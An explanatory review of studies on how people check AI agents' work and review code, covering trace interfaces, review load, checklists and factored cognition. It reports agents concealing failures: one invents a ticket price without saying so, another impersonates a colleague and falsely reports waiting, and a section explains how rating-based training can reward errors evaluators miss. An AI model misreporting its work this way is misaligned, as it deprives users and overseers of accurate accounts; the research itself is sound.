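People who give a task to an AI agent usually come back when it has finished and decide whether to accept the result. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as searching websites, running programs and filling in forms. It leaves a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and often screenshots. Users could check every line of the trace, as a referee could check every line of a proof, but few do.

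### Three studies of one agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the online cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical errors, the participant and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

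The aquarium answer depended on the children's ages, the day of the visit and where the family lived. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

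The three results cannot establish that review gets worse with complexity, because the tasks differed in too many ways. Ten out of twelve also does not measure how often people missed errors, since the agent had to make the mistake first, and some people saw it but could not correct it or did not mind it. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing and decided that the list was "probably good enough".

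The second study tested review alone. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They used three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text linked to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist, which also took them longest. Participants used each summary for a different set of three tasks, so the errors in the checklist tasks may have been easier to spot.

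People who accepted wrong answers most often did so because they thought the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The flowchart showed the plan most clearly, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace, so clicking a requirement brought up the relevant step. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

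| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when rightly accepting | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when wrongly accepting | 3.6 | 4.8 |

### What 12 people can show

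Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these results as effect sizes, using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the effect is −0.65, which is negative because they took less time.

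The effect on accuracy was 0.18, which amounts to 37 correct verdicts out of 48 instead of 35. Both extra correct verdicts came from people rejecting fewer right answers. The new interface didn't help them catch more wrong answers.

With the new interface, confidence among people who missed an error rose by 0.85. With the standard trace, people who wrongly accepted an answer had been noticeably less confident than people who rightly accepted one, so low confidence gave some warning of a missed error. With the new interface, the two groups were about equally confident. The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent was wrong to say it had met it.

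With 12 people, though, none of these numbers is precise. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the interface could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. The interval for the speed of finding errors includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it (0.01 to 1.88). Both of these results also use only part of the data, either the occasions when people caught an error or those when they missed one. Across all the answers, the effect on time was only −0.29.

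By a rough calculation, the study would need about 240 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18, assuming each person tries both interfaces and their results with the two are moderately correlated. With twelve people, it would have the same chance only if the true effect were about 0.9. The three studies are therefore better evidence of how people miss errors than of how often they do.

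Another small experiment found much the same pattern. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and shows them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to supply the correct answer if the agent hadn't. When they succeeded, they took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. With the tool, their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Their accuracy went from 75% to 82%, which is not a statistically significant difference, and from 61% to 68% on the answers the agent got wrong.

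Reviewers' accuracy did not fall to chance in either experiment. With the standard trace, Grunde-McLaughlin's participants rejected 54% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones, so their verdicts helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. But these participants knew that a researcher was watching, and many redid the task in a browser. Several said they would want something less laborious in everyday life.

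### Too long to read, too short to show the error

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a dilemma for designers of these tools. A trace detailed enough to reveal a mistake is too long for most people to read, but a summary can leave out the step where the mistake happened.

Much of a trace is irrelevant to the answer. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 traces of web tasks by hand and found that they averaged 12 steps, only three of which a person needed to verify the result. The rest included loading home pages, scrolling and abandoned searches. Longer tasks produce far more material. In the user study for *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing AI research agents, the agents worked for an average of 84 minutes and left 170 files and other items per run.

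The obvious solution of cutting a trace down to the steps that matter can hide errors, because whether a step matters can depend on whether it went wrong. "The agent looked up the ticket prices" is a good summary of the aquarium task if the agent found every price, but if it estimated one of them, the same sentence hides the error. Like a chunk in working memory, a summary saves space by making its contents unavailable. Automatic selection also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' tool found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as necessary, and a user can't easily tell when a necessary page is missing.

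Even a complete trace mainly records what the agent did, so reviewers have no step to inspect when the agent never opened a better source or never considered an option. In the third study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task.

An agent's mistake can also come long before its consequences. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs. They also describe an example from another released trace, in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. Instead of finding Alex in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Someone who opened the trace near the end would see only those reports, not the mistake that led to them.

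In the typical failed run, the original fault came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after another two thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure. Many agent errors are therefore delocalized defects, spread over time rather than over files. A reader has to connect an early decision with a contradictory observation much later, and nothing in either step points to the other.

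The annotator in that study was an AI model, Claude, which read each trace in full, so the study doesn't show how well a person would do. People seem to find the work hard. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators marked the faulty steps in long traces and had to give evidence for each one. Agreement among three of them was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues' annotators, who had the easier job of marking which steps were relevant, reached 0.80 on a similar scale.

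Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest keeping the whole trace and making it easier to navigate, as they attempted with their final interface. This seems like the right direction, since nobody has to decide in advance which details are safe to drop. But the interface's links still came from the agent's account of its own work, and participants still found the amount of material overwhelming.

### How programmers cope

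Professional programmers have more experience with agents than almost anyone, and they take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most never deliberately watched an agent's reasoning while it ran. They checked the result afterwards, and the researchers identified four assumptions that sped up this checking.

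Some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done. Some relied on passing tests instead of reading the code, although several added that this depends on the quality of the tests. Many skimmed summaries, lists of functions or diagrams for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works" about a feature he had released in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

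These shortcuts resemble the referees' and are reasonable for the same reason. Reading everything would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. But a referee who skips a routine step usually knows the field well enough to have an idea of what belongs there, whereas a developer reviewing an agent's code may have no mental picture of it. Several developers said that code they hadn't written took longer to understand, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. If the agent then corrects a mistake, the developer has to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other parts of the code too.

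One participant read and approved every line, and others checked more carefully when the code had to fit into an old, complicated system. The interviews show which checks people skip, but not how many defects get through as a result.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* uses records from a whole company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

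Within months of the order to double output, automated review was covering more changes than human review. The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. It would be surprising if reviewers had stayed as careful with twice the load, though they may have read every line of the changes they approved without comment.

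The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If reviewers had begun to miss far more defects, we might expect more reverts. The fall is evidence against a sudden surge in code so bad that programmers had to withdraw it, but it is much weaker evidence about what share of defects human reviewers catch.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Google's worst swapped-argument bug went unreported for 792 days, longer than most of this company's AI-written code had existed. The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts grows. The researchers estimate that AI use at April 2026 levels increased reverts per developer 1.4-fold and all changes 1.8-fold, so the share fell even though each developer was undoing more work.

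Bug fixes grew faster than either, by 2.6 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether these corrected old defects or new ones. Programmers who submitted AI-written changes were about five percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the following week, but also about five points more likely to submit a new feature. This suggests that they were busier, not that their code was worse, though the comparison doesn't establish whether the fixes were related to the earlier changes.

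The flat revert rate also has several possible explanations. AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did, the AI may have written code with fewer defects, or human reviewers may have skipped only the safest changes. Human reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code, since it got about 9% more comments than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval or rejection. To find out what reviewers miss, the company would have to plant known defects or carefully audit a random sample of the changes that got through. The study acknowledges that reverts miss defects and incidents, and that it can't rule out harm to quality.

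### Experiments with planted errors

The most direct test would be to plant the same kinds of error in AI-written work of different lengths, or with different numbers of linked parts, and count how many errors people find. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on code. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) has much of this design, with 65 planted defects in AI-written scientific code and 69 sound changes for comparison, but its reviewers were AI models. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The models that caught the most defects also raised the most false alarms. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave students AI-written code with planted bugs and accompanying feedback, so it is mainly about how students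 repair bugs.

The experiment in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of AI-written text. In it, 24 professionals judged 15 AI answers, between 42 and 150 words long, to critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning above it intact.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
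|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | about 20% |

People rejected right and wrong short answers about equally often, as they would if they were guessing. They did clearly better on medium answers and only a little better than chance on long ones, so the experiment doesn't show a steady decline with length. But with seven wrong answers divided among three lengths, each figure in the first column rests on two or three questions, and a couple of unusually tricky ones could have produced the whole pattern. The confidence intervals are correspondingly wide (13% to 42% for the short wrong answers). Reading 150 words doesn't strain working memory, so participants may have done badly on the short answers because they found the reasoning convincing and didn't compare it with the conclusion.

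In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level researchers checked claims from long AI-written reports on questions they had proposed in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, which the researchers had to pass to receive their full payment. They judged 60.8% of these test claims correctly.

That figure is hard to interpret on its own because four out of five test claims contained a planted error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 80%. The specialists caught between about 51% of the errors, if they recognized every sound claim, and about 76%, if they recognized none. Motivated experts therefore missed roughly a quarter to a half of the errors in their own subject. They did much better, at 90.9%, after four rounds of judging evidence that AI systems had gathered for them.

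Huang and colleagues didn't compare short reports with long ones, so their experiment shows that specialists miss errors in AI-written reports, but not how the number of connected parts affects how often they do. They also point out that checking a single claim can take hours, so the specialists may have missed errors for lack of time or patience rather than memory.

### When ratings become a training signal

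When developers use people's judgments to train AI, the errors people miss also affect what the AI learns. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This method rewards whatever people prefer, so it rewards correct answers only as far as people can recognize them.

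Random mistakes by evaluators are not too serious. If evaluators approve every correct answer and miss half of the errors at random, correct answers still earn more approval than wrong ones, so training still works, though less efficiently. Mistakes are more serious when evaluators reliably catch one kind of error and miss another. If they approve everything except the errors they can see, the kind they miss earns as much approval as correct answers.

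| | Before training | After training, good outcome | After training, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| Answers with a visible error | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Answers with a hidden error | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Answers approved | 70 | 95 | 95 |

Approval rises from 70 to 95 in both outcomes, so the developer can't tell from the ratings whether the system has learned to get more questions right or to make mistakes that evaluators usually miss. In the second case, the evaluators' detection rate has fallen from 75% to 12.5%, even though they read as carefully as before. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether the system can more easily learn to be right or to look right. On complicated questions, where being right is hard and evaluators can't easily check, learning to look right may well be easier.

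Experiments in 2024 found that training on ratings from people with limited time could make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and number of citations when judging answers, and a model can increase all three without being more accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people preferred more flattering AI models and trusted them more.

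The agent studies suggest how this could work with longer tasks. An agent that can't find the aquarium's youth price can say so, which users will see as a failure, or it can estimate the price without telling them and give a complete answer. In the first study, half of the people who got such an answer didn't notice the estimate. If they had been rating the agent for training, some of them would have rewarded it for hiding that it hadn't found the price. Developers can also train on data from people's ordinary use of a system, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. Their warning is an argument rather than a measured result, though a tired user's approval does look the same in the data as a careful user's.

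Developers can avoid part of the problem where they have another way to check an answer, such as running the code. They could also let evaluators say that they can't tell. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues offered "insufficient information to confirm" as a third verdict in their second study, and for some tasks they counted it as the correct one. If answers that received this verdict earned no reward in training, a system would gain less from errors that people know they can't check, but it would gain just as much from errors that nobody suspects.

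## Smaller changes, better ordering and checklists

The simplest remedies keep one person in charge of a review and rearrange what that person reads. The developer who wrote a change can split it up, a tool can show its parts in a better order, and a checklist can remind the reviewer what to look for. All three ought to lower cognitive load, but the experimental results on whether reviewers then find more defects are less encouraging.

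### Splitting a change in two

Programmers call a change tangled when it mixes edits for unrelated purposes, such as a new feature and a reorganization of old code. The reviewer has to work out which edit serves which purpose before judging any of them. Splitting the change should remove that step and leave the reviewer less to keep in mind at once.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this on 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. All of them reviewed the same edits to a small arcade game written in Java. Some of the edits gave one of the enemies new behaviour, and the others moved code that all the enemies used into one shared place. Together they came to about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. Everyone first added three features to the game to get to know it. Half of the participants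 then reviewed the edits as a single change and half as two, with no time limit.

The 14 people who got a single change found 20 of a possible 42 defects (48%), and the 14 who got two changes found 17 (40%). The difference is not statistically significant, and the groups are too small to estimate the true effect precisely. A rough calculation suggests that splitting the change could lower the detection rate by as much as 26 percentage points or raise it by as much as 12.

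Splitting seemed to help more with false alarms. Reviewers raised six on the single change and one on the split change, a significant difference on the study's test (p = 0.03). But no reviewer raised more than one, and Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives about an 8% chance of a result at least this uneven if splitting had no effect.

Screen recordings suggest why splitting the change may have had a real effect. People who got the split change more often opened related files before they reached a verdict. One reviewer of the single change complained that only one class used a certain function, but other classes in the same family used it too, as the reviewer could have seen by opening them. Both groups took about 14 minutes on average and were equally good at saying what the edits were for.

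Earlier studies had been more favourable. As di Biase and colleagues describe them, Tao and Kim (2015) found that students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when a tool had untangled the changes, and Barnett and others (2015) linked splitting to better understanding. These results don't directly contradict di Biase's, because someone can understand a change and still miss a defect in it. But di Biase's participants also understood the edits no better when they were split. Perhaps 100 lines were too few to confuse anyone, and the researchers suggest that splitting could still help with larger changes or with reviewers who handle many changes a day.

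The finding can be reconciled with Baum and colleagues' evidence that reviewers catch more in small changes. The small change in that comparison was less work in total, whereas splitting a tangled change leaves the total the same. Di Biase's second group read the same 100 lines as the first and looked for the same three defects, but in two parts. If a team splits a 400-line change into four and sends all four to one reviewer on the same afternoon, the reviewer still has to read 400 lines, and has to familiarise themselves with the subject four times.

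Splitting a change reduces the number of pairs of parts that a reviewer can check against each other. A change with 20 parts has 190 pairs, while two changes with ten parts each have 45 apiece, or 90 in all. If the two halves are unrelated, the 100 missing pairs never needed checking, and the split only saves the reviewer the trouble of realizing that. If the halves depend on each other, a defect that spans them lies in one of the missing pairs, and neither review will show it. For example, if one change defines `columnMoved` and another calls it with its arguments swapped, each will look fine on its own. Splitting a change by purpose is therefore safer than splitting it by length.

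### Putting related parts together

A good order should reduce what a reviewer has to remember between reading one part and reading another that depends on it. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, tried to find out what such an order looks like. They gave 12 developers the parts of a real change on shuffled sheets of paper, and asked them to sort the sheets into the best reading order and explain their choices. They then surveyed 201 people with experience of code review. From the answers, and from research on how people read, they drew six principles:

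1. Put related parts as close together as possible.
2. Give information before the reader needs it.
3. Where these two conflict, keep related parts together.
4. Treat a closely related group as one unit when arranging everything else.
5. Show related parts on the screen at the same time if you can, since nothing is closer than that.
6. Follow a rule that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible.

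The fourth principle is chunking, which the tool does for the reader. The researchers also turned the principles into a formal way to compare orders. Suppose a change contains a definition D, two calls to it, A and B, and an unrelated edit U. The order D, A, B, U keeps the related parts together and puts the definition first. A, B, D, U ranks lower because it puts the definition after the calls, though it keeps the related parts together. D, U, A, B ranks lower still because it separates the definition from the calls. The researchers deliberately left many pairs of orders unranked because they had no evidence for preferring one to the other.

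The survey supported the principles fairly well. Of 123 people asked about grouping, 102 preferred to see related parts together. Of the 108 with a preference between grouping and getting information in advance, 82 chose grouping. People agreed less about which direction the order should run. Many interviewees wanted to start with the function that makes a call and work down to the functions it uses, while most survey respondents rated the reverse order among the best.

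All of this is opinion about what would help, and Baum and colleagues present it as a theory for others to test. But they also mention a study of reading in which knowledgeable people learned more from a less coherent text, presumably because they had to think harder. A very smooth order could therefore make reviewers passive. When the same researchers later compared good and bad orders in their code review experiment, the results mostly favoured the good ones but were not statistically significant.

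### What alphabetical order costs

The usual alphabetical list of files does not follow these principles. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Breaking the Alphabet*, surveyed 1,355 developers about file order. Of those who gave an opinion, 10% considered alphabetical order optimal, 54% considered it suboptimal and the rest were neutral. Even so, 42% normally followed it. Others rearranged the files in their heads. One reported keeping the next three to six items of a personal order in mind, which would take up most or all of an ordinary working memory before the review starts.

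The survey is weaker evidence that file order makes people miss defects. Rahman and colleagues report that 63.9% of reviewers expressed concern or uncertainty about this, but most of them had answered "maybe" when asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to find bugs, and only about 8% had said yes. Reviewers may not be able to tell, since most of those Fregnan and colleagues asked denied that a file's position had affected them.

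The same team then looked for an effect of file order in the records of real projects. For *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), they collected 330,343 changes, each covering at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. They counted a file as having had a bug that reviewers missed if the next change to it included a bug fix in that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files listed first had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% of files listed 30th.

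That is a very small effect. If you picked one file with a missed bug and one without, the one with the bug would have been further down its list about 51% of the time. Even this gap may have other causes, because only a very large change has a 30th file, and files with names late in the alphabet may differ from the rest. The measure is also crude, because it implies that reviewers missed a bug in 57% of the files that anyone changed again, but many of the later fixes must have dealt with older bugs. The study tested no other order, so it can't show that a different one would work better.

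Its results on size are more surprising. Files were most likely to need a fix next if they came from changes with only two or three files (over 60%) or with more than 20 (over 59%), and least likely if the change had about ten (35% at exactly ten). Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context, which would fit the danger of splitting related parts. The result for small changes could also have a simpler cause. Programmers repairing a troublesome file probably make many small changes to it, so another fix is likely to follow however well the last one was reviewed.

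Each extra file in a change lowered a given file's odds of getting a comment by 8.7%, so ten extra files would lower them by about 60%. Yet files that later needed a fix had been slightly more likely than other files to get comments. Reviewers may have sensed which files were difficult without finding what was wrong with them.

One alternative to alphabetical order is to put the files with the most edits first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found that this did better on two measures of ranking, but those measure where files appear in the list, not how many defects reviewers find.

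Moving one file up moves others down, so a new order may only shift attention from some files to others. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues gives some indication of the net effect, because each group saw the same two defects in opposite positions. People who saw the wrong discount first and the missing `break` last found 52% of the defects, and people who saw the reverse found 44%. The difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it is best to put the files that need the most concentration at the top of the list, such as those a reviewer has to compare with something else.

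### Writing down what the code does

Reading techniques go further than reordering by telling reviewers how to read. Dunsmore found that many of the hardest defects depended on information from elsewhere, and designed a technique to deal with them. The reviewer starts with the functions that depend least on others and writes a short description of what each one returns and alters. If a function uses something from another file, the reviewer has to look it up before finishing the description. The reviewer can then use the description in place of the code, so there is less to remember and reread.

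Dunsmore's example is a function that should report whether an email address belongs to a registered user. It compares the supplied address with each user's, which looks sensible, but an accurate description would read something like "returns false if the address matches a user, and otherwise returns false". A reviewer writing that sentence would notice the defect. The reviewer has to work out the description from the code, rather than rely on an agent's summary of its own work.

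In a test of the technique, 53 students reviewed two extensions to a hotel booking system, one for a gym and one for conference rooms. Each student reviewed one extension with no set method and, two weeks later, the other using written descriptions. They had up to 90 minutes for each review.

| | Gym, no method | Gym, descriptions | Conference rooms, no method | Conference rooms, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
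| Defects found | 3.4 of 13 | 3.9 of 13 | 3.0 of 10 | 3.4 of 10 |
| False alarms | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The students found slightly more defects and raised fewer false alarms with the descriptions, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone used the descriptions second, so practice could account for both improvements.

Three delocalized defects were found only by students who wrote descriptions, and between 12% and 32% of those students found each one. Students writing descriptions mostly read the code once, slowly, and 9% of them didn't get through all of it. Students without a method typically went over the code two or three times.

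Dunsmore also noticed that eight of the nine weakest students improved with the technique, while the 12 strongest did no better or got worse. He suggested that the technique might hold back people who already read well. That is plausible, but chance alone would produce much the same pattern, because students who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next, and those who do unusually well tend to do worse.

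### Checklists

A checklist should relieve memory in a different way, by keeping track of what to look for. The experiments on goal neglect showed that people can know a rule and still fail to apply it, and a written question reminds them of it. For a third experiment, Dunsmore wrote a checklist of 18 questions. One is whether a call passes "the correct values" in "the correct order", and checking this would expose the swapped arguments in the file panel.

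A checklist doesn't reduce the amount of work. Twelve of the checklist's 18 questions apply to every function, so a change with 20 functions requires 240 checks. Reviewers had to answer all the questions about one function before moving to the next, because switching between functions makes people lose track.

In the experiment, 69 students reviewed about 200 lines of an airline booking system with 14 planted defects, eight of them delocalized. A third of the students used the checklist and a third wrote descriptions. The rest followed use cases, tracing something a customer might do, such as cancelling a booking, through the code. The checklist group found the most defects, an average of 7.3, compared with 6.2 for the descriptions and 5.7 for the use cases. They also finished soonest, but raised slightly more false alarms. Differences this large in the number of defects found would arise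 by chance about 9% of the time.

The checklist had an advantage that few reviewers could count on, because Dunsmore had derived its questions from the defects in the two earlier experiments, and 11 of the 14 new defects resembled those. A team that keeps making the same mistakes could get a similar benefit by writing its checklist from its own records. The advantage would probably shrink against unfamiliar mistakes. The experiment also had no group that reviewed without a method, so it can't show that a checklist is better than no method.

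Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2003), in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems*, concluded that the checklist was the most effective technique overall but that written descriptions seemed to deal better with delocalization. The evidence for the second claim is thin. Whenever more than half of either other group found a defect, more than half of the checklist group found it too, even if it was delocalized. The group that wrote descriptions differed from the others in doing poorly on local defects.

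All three groups struggled to find missing code. One defect was a missing call, and a reviewer who applies a checklist to the existing lines has no line to check for it. A checklist question such as "Is all the code present?" is not much help. Dunsmore argued that tracing a use case should work better because it gives the reviewer an independent account of what should happen, but the results didn't clearly support this.

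### Does a lower load help?

These experiments counted defects and assumed that the techniques worked by easing the reader's task. A later experiment also measured cognitive load. It gave the three code changes from Baum and colleagues' experiment to 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India, 67 of whom supplied complete data. Some worked without help, some had an 18-item checklist, and others had a guided checklist that highlighted one piece of code at a time and showed only the questions that applied to it. After each review, participants rated how demanding it had been and how much effort they had put in.

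Neither checklist clearly improved detection, even though the guided one should have reduced the load on working memory the most. The ordinary checklist seemed to help with change B, the most intricate of the three, and the guided one with the small change. The guided checklist's apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers allowed for stress, working hours and other differences between participants. With two checklists, three changes and two measures of performance, the researchers made 12 comparisons. Three looked promising, two of them on the same change, but about one would be expected to by chance at the lenient threshold the researchers used.

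The experiment had little chance of showing an effect, because the developers found so few defects. They detected 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B, far less than Baum's volunteers had. Most didn't review code regularly, more than half had already worked over eight hours that day, and many couldn't answer simple questions about what the code did. A checklist can't make up for that, because a reviewer who doesn't understand a function can't tell whether its arguments are in the right order.

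The ordinary checklist lowered the cognitive load that people reported on change B, as the theory predicts. But on the small change, and less clearly on change A, people who reported a higher load found more defects, probably because the questionnaire measured effort as well as difficulty. A reviewer's reported load falls when the task gets easier or when the reviewer stops trying. So an aid that makes review feel easier doesn't necessarily make it better, and a tool's designers need to count the defects found as well as ask users how hard they had to think.

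The guided checklist also took people about half an hour longer. The researchers suspect it was too rigid for long reviews, much as Dunsmore suspected that a fixed method held back the best students. An ordinary checklist leaves people free to follow up on anything that looks wrong.

The table below gives the measured effects of each aid. Where a cell compares two figures, the one with the aid comes first.

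| Aid | Study | Sample | Defects found | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a tangled change | di Biase and colleagues | 28 developers and students | 17 against 20 of 42, not significant | 1 against 6 | 13 against 14 minutes, not significant |
| Grouping related parts | Baum and colleagues' code review experiment | 18 programmers in the clearest comparison | 8.7 against 5.5 an hour, not significant | Not reported | Included in the hourly rate |
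| Place in an alphabetical list | Rahman and colleagues | 330,343 changes | Later fixes to 56.7% of files in first place and 61.5% in 30th; no other order tested | Not measured | Not measured |
| Written descriptions | Dunsmore | 53 students | 3.9 against 3.4 of 13, and 3.4 against 3.0 of 10, not significant | 3.6 against 5.1, and 4.3 against 4.7 | 88 against 84 minutes, and 88 against 89 |
| Checklist, descriptions or use cases | Dunsmore | 69 students | 7.3, 6.2 and 5.7 of 14, borderline | 3.4, 3.2 and 2.9 | 72, 77 and 82 minutes |
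| Ordinary or guided checklist | Experiment at the Indian company | 67 developers | No consistent effect | Not compared | Guided version about 30 minutes longer |

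## Dividing a judgment among people and AI assistants

All of those aids leave one person to judge the whole piece of work, while factored cognition divides the judgment among many. Someone repeatedly splits a question into smaller ones until each is small enough for one person to think through. Other people or AI systems answer these separately, and others combine the answers, level by level, into an answer to the original question. Proponents hope this will let people oversee AI work that none of them could judge alone.

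One example is the aquarium task that most users of the web agent failed, which was to find how much a family of four would save with annual passes. A coordinator splits this into questions about the cost of day tickets, the cost of passes and how often the family will go. Ticket prices depend on age and day, so the coordinator splits the ticket question again, into one for each family member. One helper looks up the price of a youth ticket on a Saturday and needs to know nothing else. Another adds up the four prices, and a third compares the totals.

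Dividing a judgment works only if every flaw that matters is visible inside at least one piece. If the agent made up the youth price, the helper who has to find a source for that price will notice. But the total also depends on whether the family lives in Washington State. If the coordinator never asks about that, the total can be wrong even when every helper is right.

One piece of a divided judgment can also be a comparison. A coordinator could give one helper the definition of `columnMoved` and every line that calls it, which would make the swapped arguments easy to see. But the coordinator has to think of making that comparison, and this may be what reviewers fail to do. Some relationships are also lost no matter how anyone splits the facts, as in Halford and colleagues' example of who played soccer where.

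### Judging an argument without seeing all of it

The research organization Ought (2020) tested factored cognition on claims about film reviews. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and argued for the claim in either case. The argument had several supporting claims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

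Other people judged the argument one step at a time. Some saw only the main claim and its supporting claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the supporting claims were true. Others saw a single supporting claim and its quotations. If the judges found any step unlikely, the main claim counted as false. The analysis covered 49 arguments with 207 steps in total, and seven or eight people judged the typical step.

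People who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the arguments, the method got 69% of claims right, accepting 10 of the 24 true ones and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the rule for combining people's judgments after seeing the results. Under that rule, a step failed if its most sceptical judge gave it less than about a 23% chance of being true. Other rules gave 59% or 55% accuracy. With a less extreme rule, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

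In eight of those nine cases, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the activists "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only those quotations could easily agree. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and said elsewhere that one had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered through the review, and the opposing expert could not fit them into a 200-character quotation. This is a delocalized defect, and dividing the work had made it harder to find.

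Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The supporting claims mentioned the politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none established that the politics caused the excitement. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations, which could not show that the review never made the connection.

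True claims were also hard to support. A review can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence, and a few short quotations won't convey this. The experiment showed no reliable difference between arguments with one level and those with two, although Ought had expected larger arguments with simpler steps to work better.

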